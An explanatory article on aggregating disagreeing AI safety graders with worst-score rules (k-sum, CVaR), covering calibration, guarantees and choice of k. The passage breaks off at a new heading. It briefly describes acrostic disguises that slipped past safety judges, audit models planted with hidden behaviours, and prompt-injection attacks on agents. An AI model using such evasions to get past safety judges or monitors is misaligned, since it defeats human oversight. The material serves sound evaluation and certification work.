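# Combining disagreeing safety graders by their worst scores: k-sum and CVaR rules for certifying AI models

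## What has to be decided when safety graders disagree

Safety certification of an AI model is a formal judgement that the model's risk is low enough for some use. It relies on ratings from a panel of graders, which can include other AI models acting as judges, automated tests, human experts and audit organisations. These graders often disagree. An aggregation rule is the formula that turns their ratings into one number, and the most familiar is the average. A worst-score rule counts only the harshest ratings, so many low risk scores cannot cancel a few high ones. The k-sum adds up the k highest risk scores on the panel. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages a chosen fraction of the scores, starting from the worst. No published study appears to have tested a k-sum over graders as a safety certificate, so the case for and against it rests on mathematics and on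 experiments with related rules, such as unanimity and median rules.

Governments have begun to decide who may certify AI models. CIO Dive reported that California's governor signed two bills in September 2026. One covers how independent organisations may check AI models against state law, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors. The state must certify the first independent organisations by 1 January 2028, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for third-party checks, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand deception. At any level, an auditor who uses more than one grader needs a way to combine their ratings.

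### The decision and its two mistakes

Suppose $n$ graders each give the same model a risk score, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, from 0 to 100, where higher means more dangerous. They are trying to estimate the true risk $t$, which might be the percentage of harmful requests that the model would fulfil in real use. The certifier sets a risk limit $L$, applies an aggregation rule to get a combined score $R$, and passes the model, fails it, or withholds a verdict until more evidence comes in.

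A rule overstates safety when $R < t$. This is most harmful when $R \le L < t$, because the rule then certifies a model that is too dangerous. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, where $t \le L < R$ and an acceptable model fails. Raising $R$ makes overstated safety rarer but false alarms more common, so we can't give a rule much credit for avoiding one mistake until we know how it affects the other.

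Suppose nine graders give a model risk scores of 62, 48, 35, 20, 18, 15, 12, 10 and 5, and the limit is 40. The mean is 25 and the median is 18. Averaging passes the model, although two graders put it above the limit. Even if the harshest grader had given it 100, the mean would have been only about 29. The maximum rule, which uses only the harshest grader's score, fails the model at 62. If the true risk $t$ is 22, the mean is close and the maximum rule wrongly fails the model. If $t$ is 50, the maximum rule is right to fail it, and the mean is 25 points too low.

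### Shared and individual error

Each grader's error is the gap between score and truth, $e_i = x_i - t$, and it has two parts:

$$x_i = t + s + u_i$$

Here $s$ is the shared error, the same for every grader, and $u_i$ is grader $i$'s individual error. By convention the individual errors average to zero, so any error the graders have in common is included in $s$.

Suppose a model has a true risk of 50 and is far more dangerous in other languages than in English. Three graders test it only in English and report scores of 36, 30 and 24. Averaging cancels their individual errors of +6, 0 and −6 but leaves the −20 error they share. With a limit of 40, the model passes whether the rule uses the average score of 30 or the highest score of 36.

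The graders' scores don't reveal this, because $s$ cancels in the difference between any two scores: $x_i - x_j = u_i - u_j$. Disagreement therefore reflects only individual error, and graders can agree closely even when they are all wrong in the same direction.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven automated safety judges on 35,508 responses to disguised harmful requests in Chinese in *Who Judges the Judges?*. Two of the disguises used acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out the harmful message. No judge caught more than 14% of the unsafe responses to one type or 27% to the other, so a panel of all seven would mostly have agreed that these unsafe responses were safe.

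### How much AI safety judges disagree

The judges disagree on other material. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) had seven AI judges label about 563,000 responses from 16 language models as harmful or safe. Their agreement was about 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. One pair of judges scored 0.67 on the two-judge version of the measure, and another pair scored 0.03. The second pair was a scorer that looks mainly at whether the response complied with the request, and a Claude model with a general safety prompt. To get clean training labels, the team kept only responses that every judge called safe or that at least five of the seven called harmful. This discarded 45% of the data, including every response that one, two or three judges had flagged. That may be sensible for a training set,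 but a certifier has to rule on those cases.

Some of the spread comes from the wording of the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. With each prompt, the judge labelled six models' answers to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. A certifier with a limit of 25% could therefore have passed or failed the same answers depending only on how the prompt was worded.

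That range is the largest among the six models; GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. Most of the movement was in copyright, where the rate changed by 39.6 points. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points, and chemical and biological hazards changed by 4.3, so the result is less worrying for those hazards than the headline figure suggests. Zhang had no human labels to compare against, so it is unclear which wording was right.

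In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found that LLM judges follow the safety policy they are given, but that some also react to its layout. The judges read records of AI agents at work and ruled each one safe or unsafe under a written policy. To measure randomness, the team reran identical prompts, and between 0.7% and 6.8% of paired verdicts differed, depending on the judge. They then rewrote the policy in ways that three annotators certified as equal in meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond its rerun noise. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of those flips went from unsafe to safe.

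Most of these judges were small, cheap models. A larger one, GPT-5.6-sol, flipped its verdicts no more often after equivalent rewording than when rerun on the same text, so sensitivity to rewording may shrink as judges improve. Its rerun flip rate was still 6.3%.

### Three causes of disagreement

Scores can differ because of noise, because graders hold different standards of harm, or because one grader found something that the others missed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews a similar scheme from research on data labelling, which separates sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. The cause matters to a certifier because each one needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

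Some disagreement between graders is noise. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, some verdicts changed on a rerun for no reason related to safety. The remedy is to repeat the measurement and average the results. Worst-score rules handle noise badly because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose nine graders have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true risk is 30 against a limit of 40. Their mean score would exceed the limit in about 0.1% of panels, while their highest score would exceed it in about 79%.

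Unlike noise, a grader's sensitivity to wording does not show up when the same prompt is rerun. In Zhang's experiment, one wording in each group tended to be stricter than its supposed equivalents. A certifier who reran that prompt a hundred times would get a steady answer and might mistake it for an accurate one, so the wording has to vary too. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that three prompt variants of one small Llama judge agreed unanimously on how to classify the behaviour in 75.1% of about 2.46 million outputs. The other 24.9% gives some idea of how many cases a single prompt would settle arbitrarily.

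Graders can also keep disagreeing after seeing the same evidence because they apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Intraclass correlations for the eight rating factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about attention-deficit disorder, for which the guidelines are less prescriptive.

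The clearest split was over whether a response made the AI's limits plain. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. Interviews showed that the stricter rater wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither position. Three raters are a small sample, but carelessness would not produce a pattern this regular. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found something similar in hate speech labeling, where some pairs of annotators highlighted exactly the same words to justify different labels.

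AI judges also split this way. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges whether responses in six languages were safe. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 for violence and other overt harms, but was about zero for regulated advice, such as financial advice, and for automated decisions about people. The judges' answers still matched about three-quarters of the time, mainly because most judges called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields. Someone could reasonably hold that view, and adding more judges would not refute it.

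The certifier has to choose a definition of harm, write it down and have every grader apply it. Until then, there is no single true risk $t$ for the panel to estimate. If the certifier skips this step, averaging the scores means certifying the model against a standard that perhaps nobody holds, and using a worst-score rule amounts to adopting the strictest standard on the panel.

Worst-score rules have the most to offer when only one grader finds a danger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on 56 models, each planted with one of 14 hidden behaviours, so the auditors' findings could be checked against the truth. An AI agent investigated each model, in one condition by ordinary chat and in another with extra transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool. Overall, the agent identified the behaviour in 30.9% of runs with the transcripts and 35.5% without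 them. Yet it recognised models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, against 17 without. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the result reversed, with 37 runs against 60. A certifier who weighted these two audits by their overall record would give less weight to the one that was better at detecting deference. The agent had ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right, so the figures don't show how often a lone alarm is false.

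It can be hard to tell whether a grader missed a danger or applied a different standard. In Yang and colleagues' tests, YuFeng-XGuard detected 64% of unsafe responses, the highest rate of the seven judges, but it passed a faithful translation of a sentence that praised smoking and dismissed talk of its dangers. MD-Judge, which detected only 47% overall, flagged the translation. MD-Judge was right under the benchmark's policy, which treats faithful translations of harmful content as unsafe, but it would have been wrong under a policy that allows such translations.

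When only one grader raises an alarm, the certifier should examine that grader's evidence and have someone else try to reproduce the behaviour. If they succeed, the other graders' low scores are mostly irrelevant to that danger, because those graders did not find it, and averaging their scores in would only understate the danger.

For the nine-grader panel, the certifier would therefore want to know why one grader gave a 62. If that grader's score falls to 30 on a rerun, the 62 was probably noise. If the nine scores converge once all the graders use the same definition of harm, they had been applying different standards. If the grader can produce a transcript of the model doing something dangerous, the other eight need to see it. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) formalizes this inquiry by having an adjudicator trace each disagreement to a protocol error, a difference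 in information or context, a defect in the test item, or a conflict over the criterion. *NUTMEG* (2025) takes a statistical approach, estimating each annotator's competence and removing labelling errors while keeping genuine differences between groups. But nine single scores for one model would give such a method very little data.

A certifier who has only the nine scores must choose a rule without knowing why the graders disagree. The mean, which passes the model, is the better choice if the high scores are noise, while the maximum, which fails it, is better if two graders caught a danger that the other seven missed. Rules that count only the highest two or three scores fall between the mean and the maximum.

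## How to compute the k-sum and CVaR of a panel

To compute a k-sum, a certifier puts the graders' scores on one scale, adds the k highest, and chooses the order in which to combine scores across graders, test items and repeated outputs. The addition is quick, but a poor choice of scale or order can change the result more than changing k would.

### Putting the scores on one scale

A k-sum includes only the highest scores, so a grader that habitually scores high will be counted whether or not it has found a problem. If one grader habitually gives 60 where the other eight give 30, it raises the mean by about 3 points and the maximum by 30.

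Mismatched scales can damage an average too. *EvoLM* (2026) used the scores of five small judge models as a training signal for grading rubrics. With plain averaging, the rubrics scored 37.9% on RewardBench 2, a test of judging ability, compared with 46.2% for the best of the other multi-judge schemes. The paper attributes the gap to averaging differently calibrated judges, which it says "destroys rank ordering". That is plausible, but the schemes also differed in other ways.

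Grades are harder to combine than numbers because they give only an order. Suppose graders use five grades, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical). The two highest grades are 5 and 2 for model A, and 4 and 4 for model B. Adding them gives 7 for A and 8 for B, so B looks worse. But if the five grades stood for 0, 1, 5, 20 and 80 harmful responses in a hundred, the totals would be 81 for A and 40 for B, making A look worse. The maximum rule avoids this problem because A has the highest grade under any coding that keeps the order, but it still requires all the graders to mean the same thing by "critical". An AI judge's score out of ten may also give only an order, and *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) treats such scores as ordinal ratings.

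Converting scores to ranks loses even more information. If each grader ranks ten harmless models, one of them still has to come last, and its rank may change when an eleventh model joins the batch. Ranks also can't be compared with a risk limit of 40. Rescaling each grader's scores to the same mean and spread causes a milder version of this problem, because a grader who happened to test the most dangerous models ends up with the same average as one who tested the safest.

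Calibration converts each grader's scores into estimates of the same quantity, the true risk. The certifier collects held-out cases, which are not used in the assessment. A more trustworthy source, such as an expert panel, has supplied the true risk of each case. Each grader scores these cases, and the certifier fits a separate map from that grader's scores to the true risks.

A common map is isotonic regression, which finds the closest fit that never goes down as the score goes up. Suppose a grader scores five held-out cases at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and their true risks are 5, 15, 12, 30 and 45. The 15 and the 12 are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 13.5. A score of 20 or 30 from this grader then counts as 13.5, and a 40 counts as 30. The average risk over the five cases stays at 21.4. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) relies on the method preserving this average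 to keep average scores accurate.

The same example shows a problem with worst-score rules. The most dangerous held-out case has a true risk of 45, and the data don't cover anything riskier. A common convention is to hold the map flat from there, so a score of 62 or 95 would also count as 45. Graders calibrated only on mild cases therefore can't report a severe one, so the held-out set needs some cases well above the limit.

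*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) calibrated a panel of three AI jurors against expert scores. The jurors rated diagnoses on a five-point scale for four qualities, including patient safety. The researchers used 330 scores from an expert panel to fit one isotonic map for each juror and quality, twelve in all. They tested the maps by five-fold cross-validation, which fits on four-fifths of the data and checks on the remaining fifth, in turn. The jurors had been stricter than the experts, so calibration raised their scores. It also brought the jurors much closer to each other, but it compressed the range of scores because the top of the scale stayed at 5. With scores in a narrower range, a worst-score rule and an average will differ less.

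Isotonic regression can also overfit. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), it memorised its training labels when the input scores took only a few distinct values. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, was the most robust default across that paper's datasets. A certifier with a few dozen labelled cases per grader would probably also do better with Platt scaling, because isotonic regression could overfit so few cases.

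Both of these methods predict the true value from the score, so they pull a weak grader's scores toward the average. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared AI judges with workers' ratings of AI responses, isotonic calibration cut average bias to 0.003 or less. But the best calibrated judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, though some of that variation was presumably noise among the workers. Suppose a safety grader's scores explained equally little of the variation in models' true risks, which average 30 with a standard deviation of 20. If the grader gave a model a score two standard deviations above its average, a straight-line calibration would estimate that model's risk at about 42.

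The alternative is to match distributions, converting the grader's top tenth of scores into the top tenth of human scores, and likewise for the rest. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) aims for this kind of match. One of its judges, Qwen2.5, consistently scored too low, and the paper supplies a fixed set of 32 conversations for calibrating future judges. Under matching, the weak grader's alarm would become a risk of 70. But a grader who guessed at random could match the human distribution perfectly, and the guesses that happened to be high would then fill the top places of a k-sum. Regression therefore seems the better default, provided the certifier also investigates lone alarms separately, because an alarm from a weak grader will barely change the calibrated score.

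The map must also be fitted to the quantity being certified. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* estimated the share of responses that workers would accept. Applying a cut-off to scores that were right on average gave a median error of 10.7 percentage points in that share. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the pooled error to 0.1 points or less. So if the true risk is the percentage of harmful requests that a model fulfils, the certifier should calibrate the probability that a response is harmful, not a severity score that is later converted to a yes-or-no label.

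Graders sometimes return nothing usable. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports one set of ratings in which four of eight judges gave unreadable answers to some of the 320 items, one of them 46 times. Each failure received a preset score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That filler does little harm to an average. In a k-sum, however, it counts among the k highest scores whenever most of the real scores are lower, and it hides an alarm if the missing score would have been 0.9. Asking the grader again is better, and the certifier should decide in advance what to do if that fails too.

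### Adding the highest scores

Write the calibrated scores from highest to lowest as $x_{(1)} \ge x_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge x_{(n)}$. The k-sum $T_k$ and the k-worst average $A_k$ are

$$T_k = x_{(1)} + x_{(2)} + \dots + x_{(k)}, \qquad A_k = \frac{T_k}{k}.$$

Dividing the k-sum by $k$ puts it back on the 0–100 scale, where the certifier can compare it with the risk limit. The nine graders from the earlier example gave 62, 48, 35, 20, 18, 15, 12, 10 and 5. With $k = 3$, the k-sum is 145 and the k-worst average is 48.3, which is above the limit of 40, so the model fails.

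| k | k-sum | k-worst average | Verdict at a limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62.0 | fail |
| 2 | 110 | 55.0 | fail |
| 3 | 145 | 48.3 | fail |
| 4 | 165 | 41.3 | fail |
| 5 | 183 | 36.6 | pass |
| 9 | 225 | 25.0 | pass |

With $k = 1$ this is the maximum rule, and with $k = 9$ it is the mean. The average never rises as $k$ grows, because each step adds a score no higher than those already counted. Here the verdict changes between $k = 4$ and $k = 5$, which is a good reason to choose $k$ before the scores come in.

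One grader can still change the result. If a rerun lowers the 62 to 30, the three highest scores become 48, 35 and 30, their average drops to 37.7, and the model passes. If the 62 becomes 100 instead, the average rises to 61.

Puerto (2015) traces the k-sum to Slater's k-centrum problem of 1978, in which a planner places a facility to minimise the sum of the k longest distances between it and its customers. With $k = 1$, the planner minimises the distance to the farthest customer, and with k equal to the number of customers, the total distance. Puerto credits the name "k-sum" to a 1990 paper by Gupta and Punnen.

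### The same number as CVaR

Finance arrived at the same calculation while measuring investment losses. Banks used value-at-risk, a quantile of the loss distribution. A 95% value-at-risk of $1 million means there is a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million. It doesn't show how large the other 5% of losses might be, whereas CVaR averages them. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) gave the measure that name and a practical way to minimise it. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to distributions made of separate values, such as a list of scenarios, so it also covers a panel's scores.

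CVaR has many names, including expected shortfall, mean excess loss, tail value-at-risk and, later, superquantile. Royset (2024) writes in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* that "superquantile" arose from a wish to free the idea from financial terms. For practitioners, he recommends describing CVaR simply as the average of the worst x% of outcomes.

Let $\beta$ be the tail fraction, the share of the distribution that counts as the worst. When $n$ graders have equal weight, each holds $1/n$ of the total, so the worst $k/n$ consists of exactly the $k$ harshest graders:

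$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{k/n} = \frac{1}{k/n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n}\,x_{(i)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_{(i)} = A_k.$$

Roth and Cui (2023), in *On O(n) Algorithms for Projection onto the Top-k-sum Sublevel Set*, state this equality for any list of equally likely values, so the average score from the three harshest of nine graders is the CVaR with a tail fraction of one third. In finance, the distribution describes what might happen, so the worst third has a probability of one third. But a panel's distribution describes only who the graders are, so a CVaR of 48.3 over the worst third does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that the true risk is that high.

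CVaR also allows tails that don't divide evenly. The worst 25% of nine graders is 2.25 graders, so the harshest two count in full and the next one counts for a quarter:

$$\frac{62 + 48 + 0.25 \times 35}{2.25} = 52.8.$$

Royset warns that people often confuse CVaR with the average of the scores at or above the quantile, or of those strictly above it. For this panel, the 75% quantile is 35, and these averages are 48.3 and 55. They equal CVaR only when no single value carries weight at the cut-off, and a panel this small nearly always has a grader's score there. Filippi, Ogryczak and Speranza (2019), in *Bridging k-sum and CVaR optimization in MILP*, use a version of CVaR that rounds the number of scores averaged up to a whole number, so 2.25 graders become three and the result is again 48.3. Rounding up never raises the result, because it only adds weight to the lowest score in the average.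 With a limit of 50, this model would pass under the rounded version but fail under exact CVaR.

The stated level can also mislead, because papers define it differently. Royset's level is the share of the distribution left out, so CVaR at 0.9 covers the worst 10%. *Wasserstein robust combinatorial optimization problems* (2023) uses the same symbol for the share included. At a level of 0.9, the CVaR of the nine graders is 62 under the first definition and 27.2 under the second. A certificate should state the tail in words, such as "the worst tenth of graders".

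CVaR can give graders unequal weights. Suppose the 62 and the 48 came from the same AI model under two prompts, and the certifier counts each as half a grader. The panel then has a total weight of eight, and its worst quarter has a weight of two, made up of half of the 62, half of the 48 and all of the 35. The CVaR is 45, down from 52.8. A k-sum can't make this adjustment because it only counts graders.

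### Two other formulas for the same result

The k-worst average is also the highest weighted average that anyone could produce from the panel without giving a grader more than $1/k$ of the weight:

$$A_k = \max_w \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i \;:\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1,\; 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{k} \right\}.$$

The value is highest when the harshest grader gets as much weight as the cap allows, then the next harshest, and so on until the weights sum to 1. With $k = 3$, each of the three highest scores gets a weight of one third. *Superquantiles at Work* (Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues, 2022) gives the general cap as $1/(\beta n)$ for a tail fraction $\beta$ and $n$ graders. For the worst 25% of nine graders, the cap is 0.444, so the weights are 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111, and the result is again 52.8.

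Royset illustrates the formula with two imaginary people who always get the same number. One trusts the probabilities but dislikes bad outcomes, so he averages the worst ones. The other has no special dislike of bad outcomes but distrusts the probabilities, so she takes the highest average that any plausible set of probabilities would give.

Suppose some weighting of the graders would give the best estimate of the true risk, but nobody knows which. If that weighting gives no grader more than a third of the weight, the k-worst average with $k = 3$ is at least as high as that estimate. If one grader is right and the other eight are wrong, the best weighting puts all the weight on that grader, and only the maximum rule is sure to give a score at least as high as that grader's.

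The other formula needs no sorting:

$$A_k = \min_c \left[\, c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(x_i - c,\, 0) \right].$$

Here $c$ is a trial threshold, and the sum is the total amount by which scores exceed it. With $k = 3$ and $c = 40$, the score of 62 exceeds the threshold by 22 and the score of 48 exceeds it by 8, so the bracket is $40 + 30/3 = 50$. The bracket is 48.3 at $c = 30$ and 56.7 at $c = 10$.

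Raising $c$ by one point adds 1 to the first term and removes $1/k$ for every grader above the threshold. The total therefore falls while more than $k$ graders are above $c$ and rises once fewer than $k$ are. Between these two ranges, the total is level and equals the k-worst average. For this panel, that happens at any threshold from 20 to 35. Royset compares $c$ to money that a firm sets aside now against a later loss. A larger reserve reduces the possible shortfall but costs the firm more now.

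Sorting is quicker for nine scores, but the minimisation form is more useful for adjusting a system to lower its CVaR, because standard optimisation software can then handle the problem. It also gives a quick way to check a panel against a limit. Any value of $c$ gives a number at or above the k-worst average, so if one value gives 40 or less, the panel's result is within a limit of 40.

*Wasserstein robust combinatorial optimization problems* notes that CVaR is an ordered weighted average, a rule that sorts the scores and gives each position a fixed weight. The mean gives every position the same weight, the median puts all the weight on the middle position, and the k-worst average splits it equally among the top $k$.

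### How the result responds to changes in the scores

The k-worst average never falls when some graders' scores rise and none fall. A certifier would want this property, which is called monotonicity. It holds because raising scores can't lower the total of any group of $k$ graders, so the highest such total can't fall either.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test, such as the mean plus two standard deviations, which adds a penalty for disagreement. Suppose two graders give model A scores of 50 and 30, and model B scores of 50 and 40. Neither grader thinks A is more dangerous than B. But A has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, which total 60 under the rule, while B has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5, which total 55. The rule ranks A as riskier because one grader thought it safer. Royset uses a similar pair of outcomes to show that the standard deviation is a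 poor measure of risk, because it also rises when an outcome is unexpectedly good.

The k-worst average is also convex. If $x$ and $y$ are two sets of scores from the same panel, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, then

$$A_k(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \le \lambda A_k(x) + (1-\lambda) A_k(y).$$

If a model passes two tests under the same limit, it will also pass when the certifier averages each grader's scores across the tests. This follows from the capped-weight formula. The weights that give the highest result for the averaged scores are also allowed on each test separately, where their result cannot exceed that test's own maximum.

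Quantiles lack this property. Suppose a certifier uses the second-highest score, so that one harsh grader can't fail a model alone. Three graders give 100, 0 and 0 on one test, and 0, 100 and 0 on another. The second-highest score is 0 on both tests. The graders' average scores across the two tests are 50, 50 and 0, so the second-highest average is 50. With a limit of 40, the model passes each test but fails when the scores are averaged. Royset gives an example with continuous distributions, where two independent losses each have a 90% quantile of 0 but the 90% quantile of their average is about 0.25.

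Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the result: $A_k(x + c) = A_k(x) + c$. The graders stay in the same order and each of the top $k$ scores moves by $c$, so their average does too. This keeps the result on the same scale as the scores, but if every grader is off by the same amount, the result is off by that amount for any $k$.

Finally, multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the result by the same number, so the panel can use either percentages or fractions. In finance, a measure with all of these properties is called coherent. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved in 2002 that CVaR is coherent for general distributions, and Filippi and colleagues proved the same for their rounded version.

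### Choosing where to take the tail

So far each grader has given the whole model one score. In practice, a grader usually rates the model's responses to hundreds of test items, and the model may answer each item several times. The certifier can take a tail over graders, items or repeated outputs, and must decide whether to do so before or after averaging over the other dimensions.

Suppose three graders check a model's responses to two items, scoring a harmful response 1 and a safe one 0.

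| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |

Taking the maximum score on each item and then averaging over the items gives 1, the share of responses that at least one grader called harmful. Averaging each grader's scores over the items first and then taking the maximum gives 0.5, the share that the harshest single grader called harmful.

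Taking the maximum item by item can never give the lower result. On every item, the highest score is at least as high as the score from any particular grader, including the one who turns out to be harshest overall. Averaging over the items preserves that. The same holds for any $k$. If $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the panel's scores on $m$ items, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_k(x_j) \;\ge\; A_k\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j\right),$$

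which is the convexity inequality extended to $m$ sets of scores. The two sides are equal when the same $k$ graders are harshest on every item, so a gap shows that the harshest graders change from item to item.

The gap can be large with real auditors. In the AuditBench experiment, the AI agent recognised excessive deference better with the extra transcripts, but recognised the animal-welfare behaviour better without them. Each version has a detection rate of about 60% across the two behaviours, while using the better version for each behaviour gives 79%. A certifier who averaged first would lose most of the benefit of two audits with different strengths.

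But taking the tail item by item also accumulates false alarms. Suppose nine graders each wrongly flag 5% of safe responses, independently of one another. Then 37% of safe responses will be flagged by at least one grader, however many items are tested. If the certifier instead averages each grader's scores over all items before taking the tail, even the highest of the nine false-alarm rates settles near 5% as the number of items grows.

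The same happens with numerical scores. If nine graders have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points on each item, the highest score is about 15 points too high on average, and the average of the top three is about 10 points too high. Taking the tail on each item keeps all of that excess. Averaging each grader's scores over 100 items before taking the tail cuts it to about 1.5 points for the highest score and 1 point for the top three.

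Averaging each grader's scores first is better when the limit applies to the model's overall rate of harmful responses and every grader has seen every item, as the nine-grader example assumes. It works poorly when graders specialise. If one grader is good at finding help with weapons and another at finding fraud, their overall averages hide these strengths. The certifier could then combine scores within each type of harm and set a limit for each. Computing the result in both orders takes almost no computation, and if the results differ widely, someone should read the responses that only one or two graders flagged.

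The choice also affects calibration. If the map from scores to true risk is nonlinear, applying it before averaging gives a different result from applying it after. The certifier should therefore calibrate the inputs to the k-sum or CVaR, which are item scores for an item-by-item rule and each grader's overall rate for a rule that averages first.

Taking the tail over test items instead of graders measures how badly the model does on its worst prompts. Laguel and colleagues show how much this choice of unit matters with a toy example, in which they fitted curves to data from five users, four of whom followed one pattern and the fifth another. An ordinary fit had an average error of 4.59 for the four similar users and 17.76 for the fifth. Minimising the tail over individual data points changed these errors to 9.88 and 13.62, while minimising the tail over users changed them to 10.87 and 11.46.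 Only the tail over users brought the fifth user's error close to the others'. Similarly, a tail over test items guards against difficult prompts but does not ensure that a dissenting grader counts.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) computes a tail average over what an AI agent might do next. At each step of a task, the system samples several candidate outputs and gives each a risk score, using fixed rules and an AI scorer. It then averages the highest scores, giving the worst ones more weight. This average is a spectral risk measure, related to CVaR, which would weight the tail evenly. If the average is less than what remains of the safety budget for the whole task, the step goes ahead. If it exceeds that amount, the system rejects the step and tries another action, and after several failures it ends the task with a safe reply.

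In a benchmark, attacks that hide malicious instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 76.9% of the time on average against four undefended models, and 45.2% of the time against the same models with this system. For Llama 3 70B, the success rate was 43.5% with the full system, 50.5% without the extra weight on the worst costs, and 69.8% with a plain average in place of the tail. The comparison is harder to interpret for GPT-5.2, because attacks succeeded more often with the plain-average version (77.8%) than with no defence (69.8%).

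Pan and colleagues take the tail over an agent's sampled outputs, which protects against a rare bad output. Their system scores every output with the same method, so if that method overlooks some kind of harm, drawing more samples will not raise the estimate. Taking the tail over graders instead protects against a danger that most of the panel missed.

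## How to choose how many of the worst scores count

A smaller k protects better against missed dangers, but it also gives more influence to a grader who is wrongly harsh. The right choice depends on how often each error occurs and how much harm it does.

### What the k-worst average guarantees

If at least $k$ graders do not underrate the risk, the k-worst average cannot fall below the true risk $t$. To prove this, take $k$ graders who each gave a score of at least $t$. Their scores add up to at least $kt$. The k-sum is the largest total that any $k$ graders on the panel can produce, so

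$$T_k \ge kt \quad\text{and}\quad A_k = \frac{T_k}{k} \ge t.$$

The other $n-k$ graders can give any scores, even zeros. The proof needs no assumptions about how errors are distributed or whether graders share them. If $k$ graders instead each underrate the risk by at most $m$ points, the result is at least $t - m$.

Suppose the true risk of the model in the nine-grader example is 48. Two graders, who gave 62 and 48, did not underrate it, so the guarantee covers $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ but not $k = 3$. The result for $k = 3$ is 48.3, which happens to be high enough because the 62 is further above the true risk than the 35 is below it. If the true risk were 50, the same 48.3 would understate it.

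The certifier can't check the condition from the scores, because nobody knows $t$. But the certifier can ask how many graders on the panel had a realistic chance of finding each kind of danger. If only two of the nine graders test the model in languages other than English, $k = 3$ offers no guarantee against a danger that appears only in those languages.

$k = 1$ is always the safest choice by this standard, since it needs only one grader who doesn't underrate the risk, but it causes more false alarms than a larger $k$. Each grader has at most $1/k$ of the weight in a k-worst average, so one faulty grader can move the result by up to $1/k$ of the scale. Ordinary noise also raises the result, especially when $k$ is small. The last column of this table is for nine graders whose errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

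| k | Graders who must not underrate the risk | Most that one grader can move the result | Average excess from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 points | 14.9 points |
| 2 | 2 | 50 points | 12.1 points |
| 3 | 3 | 33.3 points | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 5 | 20 points | 6.5 points |
| 9 | 9 | 11.1 points | 0 |

With $k = 3$ and a limit of 40, this much noise would cause about half of the models whose true risk is 30 to fail. The certifier could subtract the expected excess of 10 points, but would then lose the guarantee. If three graders were exactly right and the other six missed the danger, the corrected result would be 10 points too low.

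Whether one broken grader can fail a model by itself depends on the other graders' scores as well as on $k$. If eight graders give 15 and a broken one gives 100, the result is 43.3 with $k = 3$ and 36.3 with $k = 4$. With a limit of 40, the model fails at $k = 3$ but passes at $k = 4$.

### Treating outliers as broken graders

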